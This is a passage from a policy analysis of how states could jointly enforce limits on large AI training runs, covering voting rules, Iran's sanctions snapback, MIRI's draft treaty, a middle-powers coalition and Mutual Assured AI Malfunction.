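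The voting rule can determine whether the rival complies. In the earlier example of a penalty of 20 that needed all five partners, the rival expected to lose only about 4.6 and broke the rule. If four votes are enough to bind the fifth partner, the rival expects to lose 0.7 × 0.74 × 20, or about 10.3, slightly more than the 10 it would gain.

That result depends on the outvoted partner obeying. Exactly four partners vote in favour about 41 per cent of the time, leaving one dissenter. If the dissenter obeyed in only half of those cases, the expected penalty would fall to about 7.5. It would stay above 10 only if the dissenter obeyed in at least about 94 per cent of them. A partner whose factories the embargo depends on can therefore block it in practice, even if the voting rule allows the others to overrule it.

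The accused state should have no vote at all, unlike a permanent member of the UN Security Council, which can veto measures against itself.

### Penalties that start by default

Under most treaties, nothing happens if members fail to agree, so a rival gains by delaying them. Some treaties reverse this default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No state demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because the demand is a serious accusation.

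World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States could not block individual rulings on its own, but it could block the appointment of appeal judges, which requires consensus. Since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few judges to hear a case, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

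The five partners could let a penalty start unless four of them object. With the same probabilities as before, the penalty would go ahead about 99 per cent of the time after a real breach and about 26 per cent of the time after a false accusation.

The danger is greater if an alarm triggers the penalty without a vote. In the earlier example of false alarms, a state that obeyed the rule at all 100 of its data centres still had a 22 per cent chance of failing two independent checks at one or more of them. With an automatic penalty of 20, it would lose 4.4 on average in each round of checks. That is more than the 3 that the compute rule was worth to each partner in the mineral embargo example, so a state with many data centres might do better to stay out of the agreement.

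Partners can reduce this risk by making only a mild measure automatic, such as a two-week pause in chip deliveries, and voting on the rest. If the accused state loses 1 from the pause and the full penalty needs three votes, the innocent state's average loss falls from 4.4 to about 0.5. A state that broke the rule at one of its sites would still expect to lose about 17, almost as much as under the fully automatic penalty. But the partners would have to vote before the pause ended.

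The partners also need a rule for ending penalties. If relief requires all five votes, and each partner supports it with probability 0.8, a state that has stopped its run and admitted inspectors will get relief only a third of the time, so it has little reason to stop. If penalties instead expire unless every partner renews them, a penalized state can wait and win over one government. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia have had this weakness, because all members had to agree to renew them every six months. The partners could avoid both problems by ending a penalty when inspectors certify that the state has taken specified steps, unless four partners object.

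### Iran's snapback

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions through resolution 2231. New sanctions would have needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, and Western governments expected Russia or China to veto them if Iran cheated. Negotiators therefore reversed the default. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

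They therefore included a snapback clause. If a participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after President Trump left the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members did not accept that the country was still a participant, and most governments ignored its claim that the sanctions were back.

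Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the clause on 28 August 2025. They had offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. On 19 September a Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief for six months also received only four votes, the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE* reported. The 30 days ended on 27 September.

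This restored six resolutions. They require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. They also restrict its missile programme and arms trade, and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. The EU then restored its own broader sanctions, including a ban on importing Iranian crude oil.

Iran, Russia and China refuse to recognise the restored resolutions. China and Russia deny that the three European states had the right to use the clause, and argue that all the sanctions ended permanently when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) also objected that the Europeans had bypassed the deal's own process for resolving disputes, which allows 35 days. Britain's representative had told the Council that the clause required only a participant's notification. As late as 2 December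 2026, Iran wrote to the UN that every measure under resolution 2231 had lapsed, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

The clause brought back the sanctions, but the bodies that monitor them remained unstaffed. The Council's sanctions committee approves its reports by consensus, and a year later it still had no chair or expert panel, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). In April 2026 China and Russia apparently rejected the candidates proposed for the panel and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list. In September they vetoed a resolution to renew the panel's mandate that 11 members had supported (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*, 2026). The United States now plans a monitoring body outside the Council,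 according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). It and its partners created a similar body for North Korea.

Some governments apply the restored sanctions. France told the Council in 2026 that states from several regions had begun asking the committee for exemptions, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States alleges that Russia breached one of the restored resolutions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to a VOA editorial giving the American government's view.

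The threat of snapback did not keep Iran within the deal's limits after 2019, and triggering the clause did not persuade it to accept the European offer. Iran has accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and inspectors cannot verify where it is, according to Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*. But Iran had already lost much of its reward for complying when the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a state with a lot still to lose would react.

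The Iran case shows what a compute agreement would have to spell out. The text should name the states that may trigger the penalty and any steps they must take first. Inspectors should stay in office until members agree on successors, so that no government can stop the monitoring by blocking appointments. The penalty clause should last as long as the compute limit. Because resolution 2231 had an expiry date, Iran could hope to outlast the threat of renewed sanctions, and the Europeans had to carry it out before that date or lose the option.

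### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

Researchers have drafted similar procedures for AI. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. MIRI believes that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction.

The treaty would require members to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 of these chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a single cluster below the threshold would be little use for a forbidden run. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and inspectors would monitor those runs.

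A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could then order a challenge inspection. The accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

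If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which are measures to stop a project that threatens to produce superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes would be a last resort. A state that used them would have to publish its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

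A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand control of them to others, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions. A year is long enough for four runs like the imagined one, so surrendering the chips matters more than the notice period. A state leaving to build a forbidden system would probably refuse to surrender them. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several states renew their licences.

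The draft treaty's greatest weakness is its dependence on the two leading powers, the United States and China. Both must agree to every challenge inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The draft borrows its inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Smaller members would also bear the economic costs of sanctions they had no vote on.

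The draft partly addresses this objection. The United States and China would each run their own verification programme, and any member with credible evidence could take Protective Actions without waiting for the council. A power that blocked an inspection would therefore risk provoking the other. The threat of a confrontation between them, rather than a joint penalty, would put pressure on both. The council would review each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the state that had acted could block a finding against itself.

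Many people in Washington would also doubt that China would comply with an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, claim that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent enforcement against it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) addresses the broader problem of rivalry by citing enemies that joined forces against a greater danger, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The comparison is limited because Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when that alliance formed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI.

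### An agreement among middle powers

Another group of researchers proposed an agreement that could start without either superpower. It is designed for middle powers, which cannot win a race to superintelligence but would suffer if someone else did. Its penalties are meant to pressure other states to join a verification system such as MIRI's.

The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, a government could sign without having to confront a superpower almost alone. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the restricted chemicals, had ratified it.

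Rich countries would find the population requirement harder to meet than the GDP requirement. Anders Fogh Rasmussen's proposed group of seven democracies would have enough GDP but has less than a tenth of the world's people. Rich countries would need India to join them, or several other populous countries such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Bangladesh. Neither requirement guarantees that the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines would join.

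Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also list prohibited kinds of AI research and set a penalty for each. As a state pursued more dangerous work, members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

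Acting in unison would spread any retaliation across the members and let the rival know what to expect. But a coalition that only just met the requirements might still have little economic power. If its members accounted for 20 per cent of the rival's trade and the rival could divert half of that elsewhere, the rival would lose only 10 per cent of its trade. The researchers expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, because outsiders would lose access to more markets.

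Washington could try to split such a coalition by pressuring its members one at a time. Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, argued in July 2026 that middle powers had no coherent basis for alignment, according to the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. The agreement's designers concede that their first version did not address bilateral pressure. They suggest heavy penalties for members that defect, and think the coalition would hold only if its governments were deeply convinced of the danger.

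Penalties for leaving could keep a member in but discourage it from joining. In the earlier example, the smallest partner lost 2 by staying under pressure and nothing by leaving. A penalty of 3 for leaving would make it stay, but if it had foreseen the pressure, it would have had a reason not to sign. Compensation from the other partners would remove both its reason to leave and its reason not to sign, as long as they could afford it.

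The designers also concede that even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach. They therefore argue that governments should act early, while diplomatic and economic pressure may still be enough. If governments act late, the designers hope severe economic measures would at least slow the project and give members time to prepare a military deterrent. *The Coalition* argues that some powerful actors cannot be deterred at all, so states must make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

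### Threats of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage one another's superintelligence projects, relies on this kind of denial. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Unlike an embargo, the threat requires no treaty, vote or partner.

A system in which any state can act alone resembles the last row of the voting table. If five states can each disrupt a project, at least one is almost certain to respond to a real threat. But if each has a 20 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a threat, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will attack it. The target might then retaliate and draw the states that had correctly judged the project harmless into the conflict.

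States would also have to act before a rival gained a decisive lead, and nobody knows what level of AI capability would provide one. Suppose a state would lose 500 units of value if a rival won, but only 50 if it successfully attacked the rival's project, including the effects of retaliation. The state would do better to attack once it put the chance of the rival winning above 10 per cent, even though the project would then still have about a 90 per cent chance of falling short of a decisive lead.

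*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effects of superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict, because it is uncertain how the technology will develop and how societies will respond. Its notes cite differing views of MAIM, including an essay by David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, on how MAIM would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence.

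Defenders of MAIM reply that states can make mistakes less likely. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend clarifying in advance how a dispute would escalate, sharing more information about AI projects and building large data centres away from cities. States may also have time to judge what a rival is doing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if AI improves over months or years, China would probably notice an American project approaching superintelligence soon enough to respond, though a breakthrough could still surprise it. IAPS also sets out the opposing argument that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If so, rivals would have less reason to attack a project.

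Scher and colleagues included Protective Actions in their treaty partly for clarity. States might attack a dangerous AI project whether or not a treaty mentioned it, but with written conditions, states would know what was likely to provoke an attack and others would have a standard for judging it. A coalition could also require two or three members to agree on the evidence before any member acted. That would make a mistaken attack less likely but take time the members might not have.

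### What enforcement needs and what exists

All three designs need a way to recognise a dangerous project, and the two treaties also need members that will keep to a response even when it harms their own interests. The table lists five requirements for enforcing a compute rule jointly and how far governments had met them by early December 2026.

| Requirement | What it would take | Does it exist? |
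|---|---|---|
| Choke-point holders inside the coalition | The states that control chip design, machines, fabrication and memory accept the same rule | Partly: the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have similar controls on chipmaking tools, but no shared compute rule |
| Agreed evidence | Joint inspectors, a chip register and a standard of proof | No |
| Pre-authorised penalties | Laws that let every partner act within days of a finding | Partly: the EU and the United States have relevant powers, but none takes effect jointly when a state breaks a compute limit |
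| Shared losses | A fund or guaranteed orders for partners that lose sales or face retaliation | No |
| A way back into compliance | Published steps that end the penalty once inspectors confirm them | No |

Progress on one requirement may add little without the others. If chip-producing states had penalties ready but no agreed evidence, they could spend the whole 87 days arguing about whether a breach had occurred. If they had evidence and penalties but no fund, the partner with the most sales to lose would have a reason to question the evidence.

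MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual route to its treaty. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods together before negotiating binding limits.

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents. In May 2026 Bessent also said they would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. The protocol would target third parties, and neither government has publicly promised to tell the other about its own large training runs.

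Other states could prepare some parts of a joint response without waiting for Washington or Beijing. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments, for example, could draft matching export orders that would take effect only if inspectors reported a breach, and agree on how to share the losses. They would still need a compute limit to enforce and inspectors whose findings they had all agreed to accept.
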